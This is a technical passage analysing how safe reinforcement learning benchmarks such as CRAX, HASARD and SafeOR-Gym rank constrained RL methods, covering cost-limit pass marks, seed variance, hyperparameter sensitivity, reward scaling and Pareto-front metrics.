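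Many of CRAX's costs are close to the limit. In Point Goal, Point Push, Point Circle and Reacher Reach, the five methods that steer toward the limit (PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) produced 60 average costs across the three levels. Thirty-three were within 1 of the limit, with 20 below it and 13 on or above it. PID Lagrangian passed only half the tasks at Level 2, and its four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5.

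Tomilin and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained PPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot with a speed limit in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both, reward settled near 3,000 and cost oscillated around 25. In their tuning tests, the cost of most methods also stayed near the limit under most settings.

A small change in cost changed the winner between the two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Goal at Level 1 was 25.1, so it failed and PID Lagrangian won. In the later version, its cost was 24.9, so it passed and won. Plain PPO scored almost the same in both versions, so the task had probably changed little.

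A method can pass more reliably by targeting a lower cost. If chance moves the measured average by about 0.3 (one standard deviation), a true cost of 24.4 passes about 98% of the time. The lower target reduces reward, especially where reward rises steeply with cost. A strict pass mark therefore favours methods that leave a margin, even by accident. This partly explains PPO-Lagrangian's 96%. On Point Goal at Level 2, it earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of only 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

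### Limits that exclude nobody

PPO stays under the limit on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at Level 1, and on Walker Pathway at Level 2. Every other method does too. The limit doesn't bind in these three settings, meaning that the best policy would be the same without it, so the method that learned to move best wins. On Humanoid Height that was PPO, with a reward of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2.

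Both of PPO's wins are in these three settings, and P3O wins the third. If you leave out the two that are at Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian alone leads that level under the strict rule with two wins, while Sauté, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO have one each. Such settings also raise every method's safe percentage, and they account for all of PPO's 25% at Level 1.

They are still useful for checking whether a method's safety mechanism lowers reward when it isn't needed. The right λ here is zero, so a safe method should do about as well as PPO. FOCOPS earned about half of PPO's reward on Humanoid Height at Level 1. On Walker Pathway, FOCOPS earned 11% of PPO's reward and CRPO earned 14%. P3O, Sauté and PPO-Lagrangian all did slightly better than PPO on Walker Pathway, so the task isn't a problem for safe methods in general.

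The way CRAX applies the cost limit during training may explain some of this. Its multiplier and penalty updates use a per-step limit of 25 divided by the episode length, which is 0.0125 on the 2,000-step Pathway task. A walker that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 6 is far below the episode limit of 25, but its cost per step is 0.03, more than twice the per-step limit. The update would then push it to reduce cost when it mainly needs to learn to walk. FOCOPS and CRPO finished with costs of 6.2 and 7.3, and a fall alone adds 5, so their results are consistent with frequent falls.

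Designers can find these settings by training PPO first. If PPO's cost is already under the limit, they can lower the limit or make the task harder. CRAX makes Humanoid Height harder at Level 2 by lowering the ceiling from 1.30 to 1.15 metres, which raised PPO's cost to 52.1.

### A different favourite in HASARD

Tomilin had helped create HASARD, a camera-based benchmark, a year earlier. Its developers compared six of the same methods, without FOCOPS and CRPO, on six tasks at three levels, with five seeds each. They reached a different conclusion, judging PID Lagrangian arguably the most effective method because it consistently met the constraints and most often outperformed the rest.

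If any average cost over the limit counts as a failure, PID Lagrangian failed in 9 of the 18 settings and P3O in only 8. But PID Lagrangian was never over the limit by more than 5%, and its frequent but small misses look more like precise control than poor safety.

Here the pass mark changes the size of the lead but not the leader:

| Pass mark | PID Lagrangian | P3O | PPOCost | Sauté | No method qualifies |
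|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 8 wins | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 settings |
| 5% above the limit | 14 wins | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

In CRAX, PID Lagrangian has one win at each of the three pass marks used above, so the choice of pass mark doesn't explain why its results differ between the two benchmarks. They also differ on reward alone. PID Lagrangian earned more than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 HASARD settings but in only 11 of the 24 CRAX settings. The cause must be the tasks, the software or the tuning.

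### Keep the line or soften it?

The case for a strict pass mark is that the limit of 25 represents the most harm someone decided to accept. A researcher who fears a narrow miss can train at 24 and give up a little reward. Allowing a tolerance also creates the same problem at a new threshold. At a pass mark of 30, CRPO's overall lead in CRAX depends on Humanoid Velocity at Level 2, where its reported cost is 30.0. If that counts as a failure, P3O is ahead again.

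A loose tolerance can also let real violations pass. CRPO's costs on Humanoid Velocity were 29.0, 30.0 and 36.3 at the three levels, and it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at each of them. Bad luck is a poor explanation for such a steady overshoot. A benchmark needs a way to distinguish it from a result like FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 on Point Goal.

Designers could partly solve this problem by stating a small tolerance before anyone trains. With a cutoff of 25.5, FOCOPS would pass on Point Goal and CRPO would still fail on Humanoid Velocity. Reporting the size of the violation also helps. On Safety Gym's scale, where PPO's violation counts as 1, FOCOPS scores about 0.001 on Point Goal. But scores on this scale depend on how far PPO exceeds the limit. CRPO on Humanoid Velocity and P3O on Point Circle both exceeded the limit by 4 at Level 1, yet they score 0.004 and 0.2 because PPO's cost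 was 1,153 on the first task and 45 on the second.

Anyone who wants a strict standard has good reason to prefer a confidence bound, because an average of 24.9 over ten seeds doesn't establish that the true cost is below 25. If the runs have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% upper bound on the true cost is about 25.5, so they don't show that the method is safe. If FOCOPS had the same spread around 25.1, its lower bound would be about 24.5, so its runs wouldn't show that it was unsafe either. The results table should mark both methods as undecided.

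Adding seeds would lower the upper bound only slowly. A method averaging 24.9 with that spread would need about 270 seeds to bring its upper bound under 25, whereas one averaging 24.0 passes with ten. Designers therefore still have to leave a margin under this test, as they do with a strict pass mark, but the margin now depends on how variable the method is. CRAX's charts show confidence intervals, but its pass/fail verdicts use only the averages.

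A table could also report the share of runs that comply, because people deploy the policy from one run. It should then also report the size of the worst violation, because the share doesn't show how far a run exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and nine of a method's ten runs have a cost of 20 while the tenth has a cost of 69. The method passes with an average of 24.9, but one run in ten produces a policy with nearly three times the permitted cost. Another method has five runs at 24.0 and five at 26.2. It fails with an average of 25.1, and its compliance rate is 50% compared with the first method's 90%, although its worst run is only 1.2 over the limit.

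## Could other seeds or settings reorder the methods?

Most of the averages in the tables so far come from three to ten training runs with one choice of settings. Repeating the runs with new random seeds or a different step size would change the averages, and sometimes which method ranks first.

Researchers have known for years that reinforcement learning results can depend on the random seed. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and got two average learning curves that looked like those of different algorithms. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues urged researchers who can do only a few runs to report intervals as well as averages. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still lists sensitivity to settings and starting points as a weakness of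 the field, and notes that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges.

### Two intervals, one for each score

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an average. If you repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the true average. For n runs whose results have a standard deviation of s, the textbook interval extends t × s/√n on either side of the average, a distance called the half-width. The factor t corrects for estimating s from only a few runs.

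| Seeds | t | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 × s |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 × s |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 × s |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 × s |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.5 × s |

The steep drop at the top comes mostly from t, because s is very uncertain with only two runs. Beyond five seeds the interval narrows more slowly, and halving its five-seed width takes 12 or 13 seeds in total.

Safe reinforcement learning needs separate intervals for reward and cost, because the winner is usually the method with the highest reward among those under the cost limit. An error in either score can change the winner, and one score may be much less certain than the other. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a Lagrangian method on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, using five seeds. The method's reward was 897 ± 78, a margin of about 9%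 of the average. It broke the speed limit on 27% ± 14% of time steps, a margin of about half the average.

Random variation in cost can be enough to rank one of two equally good methods above the other. In an invented example, both methods have the same true reward and a true cost of 24, against a limit of 25, and the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 3. With three seeds, each method has a 28% chance of averaging above the limit. In about 40% of repeats of the experiment, exactly one method meets the limit and ranks first, whatever reward it earned. This happens in 25% of repeats with ten seeds and 13% with twenty.

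### Twenty seeds in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly the intervals narrow as seeds are added. They trained plain PPO and the seven safe methods with 20 seeds each on all eight Level 1 tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. Across methods and across reward and cost, the half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They judged the gains beyond five seeds to be small and used ten for their main results.

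Individual tasks differed widely from the average. At ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The hardest tasks were still near 30% at 20 seeds because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. Each additional failure increases the measured spread, which offsets the benefit of more runs.

If two methods each have an interval of 22% at five seeds, then by the textbook formula their means must differ by about 26% before the difference is clear. Some winning margins in CRAX are far smaller. On Walker Pathway at Level 1, P3O won with a reward of 9,137, compared with 9,095 for Sauté and 8,974 for PPO-Lagrangian. These leads are 0.5% and 2%, on a task where the typical half-width is 30%. P3O's lead over PPO-Lagrangian on Spider Lift, 16.6 to 15.5, is no more convincing, so both results are best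 read as ties.

The percentages are averages over eight methods, so one method may be much steadier than the figure for its task suggests. They also become very large when the mean is close to zero. FOCOPS earned a reward of 0.4 on Spider Lift, so an uncertainty of 0.4 would count as 100%, even though the robot clearly hadn't learned to walk. This may help explain why the half-width on Spider Lift reached 382% at two seeds.

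### When three runs happen to agree

The interval is calculated from the spread of the runs you have. If those runs happen to be alike, the interval is narrow, even though the next run could be very different.

Suppose a robot learns its task in 80% of runs and earns about 100, but gets stuck in the other 20% and earns about 10. Its true average is 82. If we train it with three seeds, all three runs will succeed about half the time. If they earn 98, 100 and 102, the 95% interval is 95 to 105, which excludes the true average. If one run gets stuck and they earn 98, 100 and 10, the average is 69 and the interval is about -58 to 197. With three seeds, the interval is therefore either misleading or too wide to use. The chance that every run succeeds falls to 33% with five seeds, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty.

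Tomilin and colleagues found that the intervals on Reacher Reach and Point Push were misleadingly narrow with three seeds and wider with 20. The first three runs had produced similar results by chance, and the next 17 produced different ones.

### Three seeds against ten

Those two tasks also appear in CRAX's tuning tests, which used three seeds. Each method's default settings were part of those tests, so for five methods the paper has both a three-seed result and a ten-seed result after 500 million steps. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

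| Method | Point Push, 3 seeds | Point Push, 10 seeds | Reacher Reach, 3 seeds | Reacher Reach, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 32.1 / 25.2 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 56.8 / 24.0 | 100.2 / 23.9 |
| PID Lagrangian | 20.8 / 25.2 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 67.9 / 24.2 | 89.4 / 23.4 |
| P3O | 47.9 / 25.3 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 31.4 / 25.4 | 98.6 / 24.6 |
| FOCOPS | 52.8 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 120.7 / 24.1 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
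| Sauté | 16.6 / 48.4 | 41.7 / 244.3 | 24.8 / 12.1 | 176.6 / 6.2 |

On Reacher Reach, PID leads PPO-Lagrangian by 11 with three seeds and trails it by 11 with ten, so whether PID's extra terms seem to help or hurt on this task depends on the number of seeds. The safety verdicts also change on Point Push, where all five methods fail with three seeds but three of them pass with ten. Results on Point Goal, the third task in the tuning tests, were much steadier, and every method's reward changed by less than 1.

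Seeds alone may not explain all of these differences. The listed settings match, including the run length, the multiplier learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian and the gains for PID, but every method scored higher on Reacher Reach with ten seeds than with three. That would be odd if only luck differed. Sauté's jump, which already cast doubt on its win there, is even harder to explain. If its three runs are among the ten, the other seven must have averaged about 242, well above the 206 that PPO earned with no constraint.

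The code, the task or the way results were measured may have changed between the two experiments. The main text describes test episodes with the final policy, whereas the appendix on settings describes totals from training episodes. The order of PID and PPO-Lagrangian on this task is therefore unreliable, but we can't tell from the two tables how much of the reversal is due to seeds.

### A case where more seeds changed little

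Adding seeds doesn't always overturn a result. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* first tested its method with three seeds on eight tasks, then added three more seeds. In its results, a cost of 1 equals the limit, and most rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With six seeds instead of three, the average cost stayed under the limit on all eight tasks. The average reward changed by 0.04 or less on six of them. The largest change was on AntRun, where the average reward fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Since the six seeds include the original three, the three new seeds must have averaged a reward of about 0.11 there.

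The order of the methods changed on only one task, DroneCircle. The new method had led FISOR, an earlier offline method, by 0.49 to 0.48, but with six seeds its reward fell to 0.47. It had ranked first on only two tasks, so this small change leaves it first on one. FISOR's score still comes from three seeds, and a rerun could raise or lower it.

A verdict can also be uncertain even when adding seeds doesn't change it. On DroneRun, the average cost over three seeds was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two of the policies must have had costs of about zero and the third about 2.04. The method passed even though one of its three policies had about twice the permitted cost. With six seeds the average was 0.74, which still passes, but the 95% interval reaches about 1.4, above the limit.

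### One setting that changes the order

PPO has a clip setting, ε, that discourages large updates. At ε = 0.3, changing an action's probability by more than about 30% in one update brings no further gain in the training objective. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 10%. PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O use this setting, but FOCOPS doesn't.

CRAX took its default of 0.3 from software tuned for robots that walk without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the shared settings one at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. These are the rewards on Point Push, all at costs between 21 and 27:

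| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip lowered to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Bonus for random actions raised fourfold | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| No bonus for random actions | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Policy learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Policy learning rate cut to a fifth | 10.1 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 49.8 |

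FOCOPS leads by 16 points of reward with the default settings, but trails the other three methods by about 31 with the lower clip. Changing FOCOPS's own settings might have helped it, but the best reward it reached on this task in any of the tests was 71.2, in a longer run, which is still about 10 below the other three with the lower clip.

Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though three seeds can mislead on this task. All three methods improved by roughly 50, whereas their results with default settings differed by at most about 14 between experiments.

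The new scores are also higher than the 64.5 that plain PPO earned in the main results, where its cost was 228. The clip of 0.3 must therefore have lowered PPO's score too, so PPO is a poor reference point on this task.

When every method gets the same bonus for random actions, any shared value will favor some methods over others. Raising the bonus more than doubles the reward of three methods but cuts FOCOPS's by 40%. Removing it eliminates nearly all of the three methods' reward and slightly helps FOCOPS.

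CRAX's main comparison keeps the clip at 0.3. FOCOPS wins there on Point Push, with a reward of 64.3 against 26.6 for the next safe method, but that win probably depends on the clip setting. The tuning tests cover only three of the eight tasks, so a lower clip might not help a robot learn to walk. A shared configuration is easy to describe and takes little compute to run, but it doesn't show each method's best performance.

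The alternative is to give each method the same tuning budget and report its best setting. This tends to overstate performance, since the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. The shared tests covered 11 configurations for each PPO-based method. If all 11 were equally good, the best three-seed average would be about 1.6 standard errors too high. Researchers can remove this bias by rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds.

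Noise can also make a setting look more important than it is. P3O starts with a small penalty on cost, κ. On Reacher Reach, its reward was 66.5 at κ = 0.001, 31.4 at the default of 0.01 and 76.5 at 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues cite this difference, a factor of about 2.5, as an example of the largest effect that a safety setting had on the PPO-based methods. But it would be strange for the middle value to be so much worse than both of its neighbours, and in the ten-seed results the default earned 98.6, more than either alternative. The apparent effect of κ may be due only to three poor runs at the default.

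### Multiplying the rewards

Even the units of reward can affect a comparison, although they make no difference to the task. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by ρ. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the best policy within the limit. The Lagrangian, however, becomes

ρJ_R − λ(J_C − d) = ρ[J_R − (λ/ρ)(J_C − d)]

The bracket is the original Lagrangian with λ/ρ in place of λ, so λ must be ρ times as large to produce the same behaviour.

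In the invented Point example, the robot drove around the hazards when λ was between 0.25 and 0.75. If all rewards are ten times as large, this range becomes 2.5 to 7.5. A robot that cuts across the hazards has a cost of 60, so with a cost limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.35 per update. It reaches the original range after one update and the new one after eight, so rescaling the rewards alone makes the robot keep crossing the hazards for seven more updates.

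If rewards are multiplied by ρ, the designer has to multiply the starting λ and all three PID gains by ρ too to reproduce the original training run. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this with the ordinary update. Training looked the same with K_I = 0.1 and rewards multiplied by 10, with K_I = 0.01 and normal rewards, and with K_I = 0.001 and rewards divided by 10.

They also proposed a correction, the same rescaling of the cost gradient that the Leiden study used. With cost's share u = λ/(1 + λ) as before, the policy moves in the direction

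(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

If the reward gradient has length 2 and the cost gradient has length 4, then β = 0.5, and at λ = 1 both terms have length 1. If rewards grow tenfold, the reward gradient has length 20, β becomes 5, and both terms have length 10. The combined direction is unchanged, and many optimisers are largely unaffected by the overall length. Without the correction, the terms would have lengths 1 and 2 before the change, and 10 and 2 after it.

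Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three training runs looked very different without the correction, and λ hadn't settled by the end of the run with the largest rewards. The correction made reward (apart from its units), cost and λ follow nearly the same path in all three runs. Another version, which compared how far each objective would change the policy's behaviour, also worked but less consistently.

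The units of cost still matter after the correction. If a designer counts each unsafe step as 10 instead of 1 and raises the limit tenfold, β cancels the change in the cost gradient. But the measured violation J_C − d becomes ten times as large, so λ moves ten times as fast unless the designer also reduces the gains.

Reward units can change the rankings because they affect some methods and not others. CRPO never weighs reward against cost, so scaling up the rewards should hardly affect it, but it would effectively slow PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. CRAX uses the same multiplier settings on Point Goal, where good rewards are around 37, and on Walker Pathway, where they are around 9,000. It also normalises the quantities PPO learns from, which may remove part of the difference.

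### Does the multiplier's learning rate matter?

The studies seem to disagree about this. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with three learning rates for λ, using three seeds and 500 million steps. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost:

| Learning rate for λ | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 34.5 / 24.5 | 32.1 / 25.2 | 56.8 / 24.0 |
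| 10 | 34.4 / 24.9 | 39.4 / 25.1 | 50.7 / 22.3 |
| 30 | 34.1 / 25.0 | 23.7 / 24.9 | 40.6 / 28.3 |

Across all the tuning tests on the first two tasks, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within 2 of the limit, apart from two PID settings at 21.1 and 28.3. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the safety of these three methods is robust to such tuning choices. They don't extend this conclusion to P3O, whose cost reached 49.8 on Reacher Reach, or to Sauté. Sauté's costs were either 84 to 102 or below 12, depending on the discount on its safety budget.

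In the 2020 experiments, however, this learning rate (K_I) strongly affected how much the agent violated the limit. Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found that raising the rate could sharply degrade the performance of Lagrangian methods, especially a variant in which a second network predicts a separate λ for every state. They advise keeping it far below the policy's learning rate.

Much of the conflict with Stooke and colleagues arises because the two teams measured different things. CRAX's tuning tests report cost at the end of training, whereas Stooke and colleagues added up the violations over the whole run. Suppose cost starts at 100 and falls steadily to a limit of 25, over 5 updates with a fast multiplier and over 50 with a slow one. The violations add up to about 190 in the first case and 1,900 in the second. If training continues for another 2,000 updates, both runs have the same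 final cost of 25.

The CRAX runs were also much longer, at 500 million steps compared with about 40 million in one of the 2020 experiments, which gives a slow multiplier more time to adjust. They used 2,048 simulated robots at once, compared with 104. In the 2020 experiments, each update of λ used about 13 episodes' worth of experience. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, an average over 13 episodes has a standard error of about 8, and an average over 2,048 has one below 1. A fast multiplier reacts to every error in the measured cost, so it does less damage when those errors are small.

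CRAX also tried a narrower range of rates, tenfold compared with at least a thousandfold in Stooke and colleagues. Because CRAX's updates use the cost per step, the same rate has a stronger effect in shorter episodes. A rate of 30 amounts to 0.15 per unit of episode cost on Reacher Reach, which lasts 200 steps, but only 0.015 on Point Push, which lasts 2,000. The one clear overshoot in the table, a cost of 28.3, occurred at the strongest of these effective rates, but with three seeds on that task, it could be chance.

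These differences don't fully explain the 2022 finding, because Zhang and colleagues also looked at performance at the end of training. Their setting was also unusual because they wanted policies with no unsafe steps and set the limit close to zero. With such a limit, λ hardly ever falls, so a faster rate would mainly make the agent give up on reward sooner. Their methods learn from stored experience and estimate cost with a network, and errors in that estimate affect λ. A result from PPO with a limit of 25 therefore doesn't contradict their finding.

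The best learning rate for the policy also depends on λ. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car with λ fixed. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but the lower rate did better at λ = 5. A larger λ makes the objective steeper, so the policy needs smaller steps. When λ swings during training, no single policy learning rate suits the whole run, and a multiplier learning rate that looks bad with one policy learning rate may be fine with another.

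Chen and colleagues therefore shrink the policy's steps as λ grows. One of their rules sets the policy rate to 0.001/(λ + 3), which is about 0.00033 at λ = 0 and 0.000125 at λ = 5. A second rule divides by the square of a similar sum. They compared both rules with a constant rate at eight overall step sizes and a cost limit of 10. The first rule won at two step sizes and the second at five, and nothing met the limit at the remaining one. But at the default step size, the first rule won with a mean cost of 9.98 over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 6. The 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 17, so it's unclear whether the winner was within the limit.

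CRAX's reward results match the earlier studies more closely than its conclusion about safety suggests. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Reacher Reach fell from 56.8 to 40.6 as the multiplier sped up, a drop that both earlier teams would predict. Repeating the sweep over a thousandfold range with ten seeds, and reporting violations during training alongside the final cost, would test the disagreement over safety directly.

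## What does a front of reward against cost show, and what can it hide?

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and cost, and strictly better on at least one. A Pareto front keeps every policy that no other policy dominates. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, also define a looser condition, weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy be strictly better on every measure. If the only two policies both earn a reward of 20, at costs of 10 and 30, the second is weakly optimal but not on the front, because the first earns the same reward at a lower cost.

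### One method many times, or many methods once

Papers plot two kinds of front. One is a curve for a single method trained at many cost limits or many values of λ. It shows which trade-offs between reward and cost the method can reach on a task, and how much reward it gains for each extra unit of cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), the extended Leiden study, plots such curves for PPO.

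The other is a front across methods, with one point for each. It shows whether any method, as trained, beat another on both measures.

To choose a method before you know the limit, you need a curve for each one, and the curves will often cross. In *Dominance Move* (2017), Li and Yao extend dominance to sets. One set dominates another if, for every point in the second set, the first has at least one point that dominates it. They note that the sets different optimisers find typically don't dominate each other, so this test seldom settles a comparison.

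Neither kind of front shows whether a method hit its target. On Walker2d in the Leiden study, the fixed multiplier kept cost far below the limit of 25 but earned about 460 less reward than the adjustable multiplier, which also met the limit. Both results could sit on a front because neither dominates the other, but a user who had asked for a cost of 25 would have gained nothing from the fixed multiplier's lower reward.

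### How SafeOR-Gym picks a winner

Ramanujam and colleagues used a front across methods for SafeOR-Gym, their benchmark of industrial planning problems, because combining reward and violation in one number can obscure the trade-off. In each environment they first find the algorithms that no other algorithm dominates. They then rescale reward and cost to between 0 and 1 and give each remaining algorithm the score

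S_α = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃

where R̃ and C̃ are the rescaled reward and cost, and α is the weight on reward. They calculate S_α at 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm that wins at the most values is the best performer in that environment.

In one environment, the agent runs three compressors at an air separation plant, schedules their maintenance and can buy gas from outside. The rewards are negative because they are expenses. The last column below is a recalculation from the published averages, with each measure rescaled between the lowest and highest of the eight results:

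| Method | Reward | Cost | Undominated? | Wins at α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 19.9 | Yes | 0 to 0.35 |
| CRPO | −1,277 | 25.6 | No | – |
| CPO | −1,284 | 29.6 | No | – |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | Yes | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| P3O | −1,188 | 752 | No | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with PID | −274 | 11,461 | Yes | 0.61 to 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −1,701 | 11,676 | No | – |

The two SAC methods rank first at 40 of the 101 values, more than any other method, and are also the best performers in the published results. However, their cost is more than 450 times the limit of 25. Ramanujam and colleagues also found that SAC-Lagrangian had the highest rates of maintenance failure and unmet demand, so it kept its expenses low partly by not delivering the gas. TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first in a table with a fixed limit because it is the only method that meets the limit.

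The weight α replaces the earlier cost limit, and someone still has to choose it. Dividing S_α by α gives R̃ − ((1 − α)/α)C̃, which is reward minus a multiplier times cost, so choosing α means deciding how much reward a unit of cost is worth. At α = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 on the rescaled measures, or about 0.12 units of reward per unit of cost on the original ones. Counting wins over the whole range of α also involves a decision of this kind, because it gives equal weight to a plant manager who cares almost entirely about expenses and one who cares almost entirely about safety.

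A third method can also change how two others rank by this count, as a third candidate can in an election. In a variant of the same environment that adds random compressor failures, SAC-Lagrangian again wins at about 40% of the values, but TRPO-Lagrangian wins at just over half and becomes the best performer, as it is in the published results. The main difference is that P3O now dominates FOCOPS, which had won at a quarter of the values in the original version.

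Rescaling also makes the ranking depend on which methods are compared. With all eight methods, FOCOPS overtakes TRPO-Lagrangian at α = 0.36. Without the two SAC methods, it does so at 0.18, and without DDPG-Lagrangian as well, at 0.47, even though the results of FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian are the same in all three cases. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favor high-reward methods over more of the range of α.

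A front always contains at least one method, even when every method is unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian was the best performer in three of the eight main environments, but in two of those its cost was 71 and no method's cost was under 25. A method on the front can also be far from the best possible result. On an inventory problem, all eight methods had zero cost, so CRPO dominated the rest with a reward of 7,599. An optimisation solver showed that 11,266 was possible, and a textbook rule that reorders a fixed quantity when stock runs low reached 10,949.

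### Measuring a whole curve

When curves cross, researchers often reduce each one to a number called the hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of results dominates, up to a reference point that marks the worst values that count. With only reward and cost, this size is an area. The main advantage of hypervolume is that if one set of results dominates another, its hypervolume is larger.

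Take two invented methods. Cautious can reach a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, or 14 at a cost of 15. Bold can reach 6 at a cost of 10, or 24 at a cost of 25. Cautious is better under any limit from 5 up to 25, and Bold is better from 25 on. If rewards count from zero, the areas are:

| Highest cost counted | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 310 | 210 |
| 40 | 450 | 450 |
| 60 | 730 | 930 |

For Cautious at 60, the area is 10 × 10 for costs between 5 and 15, plus 45 × 14 for costs between 15 and 60. The winner changes between the rows even though the methods are the same. Li and Yao give a similar example in which one set leads 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails 48 to 49 with another.

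The reference point also sets the lowest reward that counts, and zero isn't an obvious choice when rewards can be negative. With costs counted up to 45 and rewards counted from zero, Bold leads Cautious by 570 to 520. If rewards count from −20, Cautious leads by 1,320 to 1,270.

Dividing Cautious's area of 730 by the reference cost of 60 gives 12.2, the average reward it would earn if the limit were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60 and the robot stayed parked whenever the limit was below 5. The reference cost therefore determines which limits are included in the average. If it is set at 25, results with a higher cost add nothing to the area, which largely restores the old pass mark.

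Researchers often put the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) notes that when methods differ greatly, the weaker ones can still fall outside the region this point bounds and score zero. It takes the reference point from randomly sampled solutions instead. For a robot task, the cost of unconstrained PPO would be a reasonable reference value, provided the designers fix it before anyone compares methods.

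Li and Yao propose the dominance move, a measure that needs no reference point. It is the smallest total distance that the points in one set must move for that set to match or beat every point in the other. Cautious has to move 10 (its second point needs 10 more reward) and Bold has to move 13, so Cautious is slightly ahead. But the measure adds units of reward to units of cost, so its rankings can depend on the choice of units. If all rewards were ten times as large, Cautious would have to move 100 and Bold only 20, so Bold would be ahead. Changing the units doesn't affect hypervolume rankings.

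### A policy that no multiplier finds

Return to the robot that could learn only policy A, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, or policy C, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 40. Now add policy B, with a reward of 14 and a cost of 20. No policy dominates B, and under a limit of 25 it is the best single policy. These are the scores, reward minus λ times cost:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | **26** |
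| 0.5 | **10** | 4 | **10** |
| 0.9 | **10** | −4 | −6 |

B beats A only if λ is below 0.2, and it beats C only if λ is above 0.8. No λ satisfies both conditions, so B is never the best of the three. Adjusting λ during training doesn't help, because A or C still scores higher than B at every update.

The Leiden sweep uses 25 values of λ from 0.1 to 10. On this problem, nine of them would produce C and 16 would produce A. None would produce B, the policy that a designer with a cost limit of 25 would want. A smooth curve through the results would also pass through a reward of 20 at a cost of 20, which no single policy can reach.

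The gap disappears if the robot may mix policies. Using A in half the episodes and C in the other half gives an average reward of 20 at an average cost of 20, which dominates B. More generally, Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums of the objectives can reach every Pareto optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), no policy can dominate a mixture that lies on the upper surface formed by the best deterministic policies.

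Another way to mix policies is to randomise individual actions instead of drawing a whole policy before each episode. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study problems that run indefinitely and have finitely many states and actions. They prove that the front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies. Neighbouring corners differ in only one state, so a policy can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising its action in that state. The costs average out over a long run, which avoids the episodes at a cost of 40 that a draw between A and C produces.

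The right probability depends on the share of time you want under each policy and on how often each policy visits the state where they differ. Suppose you want half the time under each, and that state comes up in 10% of steps under the first policy and 30% under the second. Luo and Pappas's formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), so the agent should take the first policy's action in a quarter of its visits to the state. That action leads to about 10 steps before the next visit, compared with 3.3 for the other action, so the agent spends equal time under each policy.

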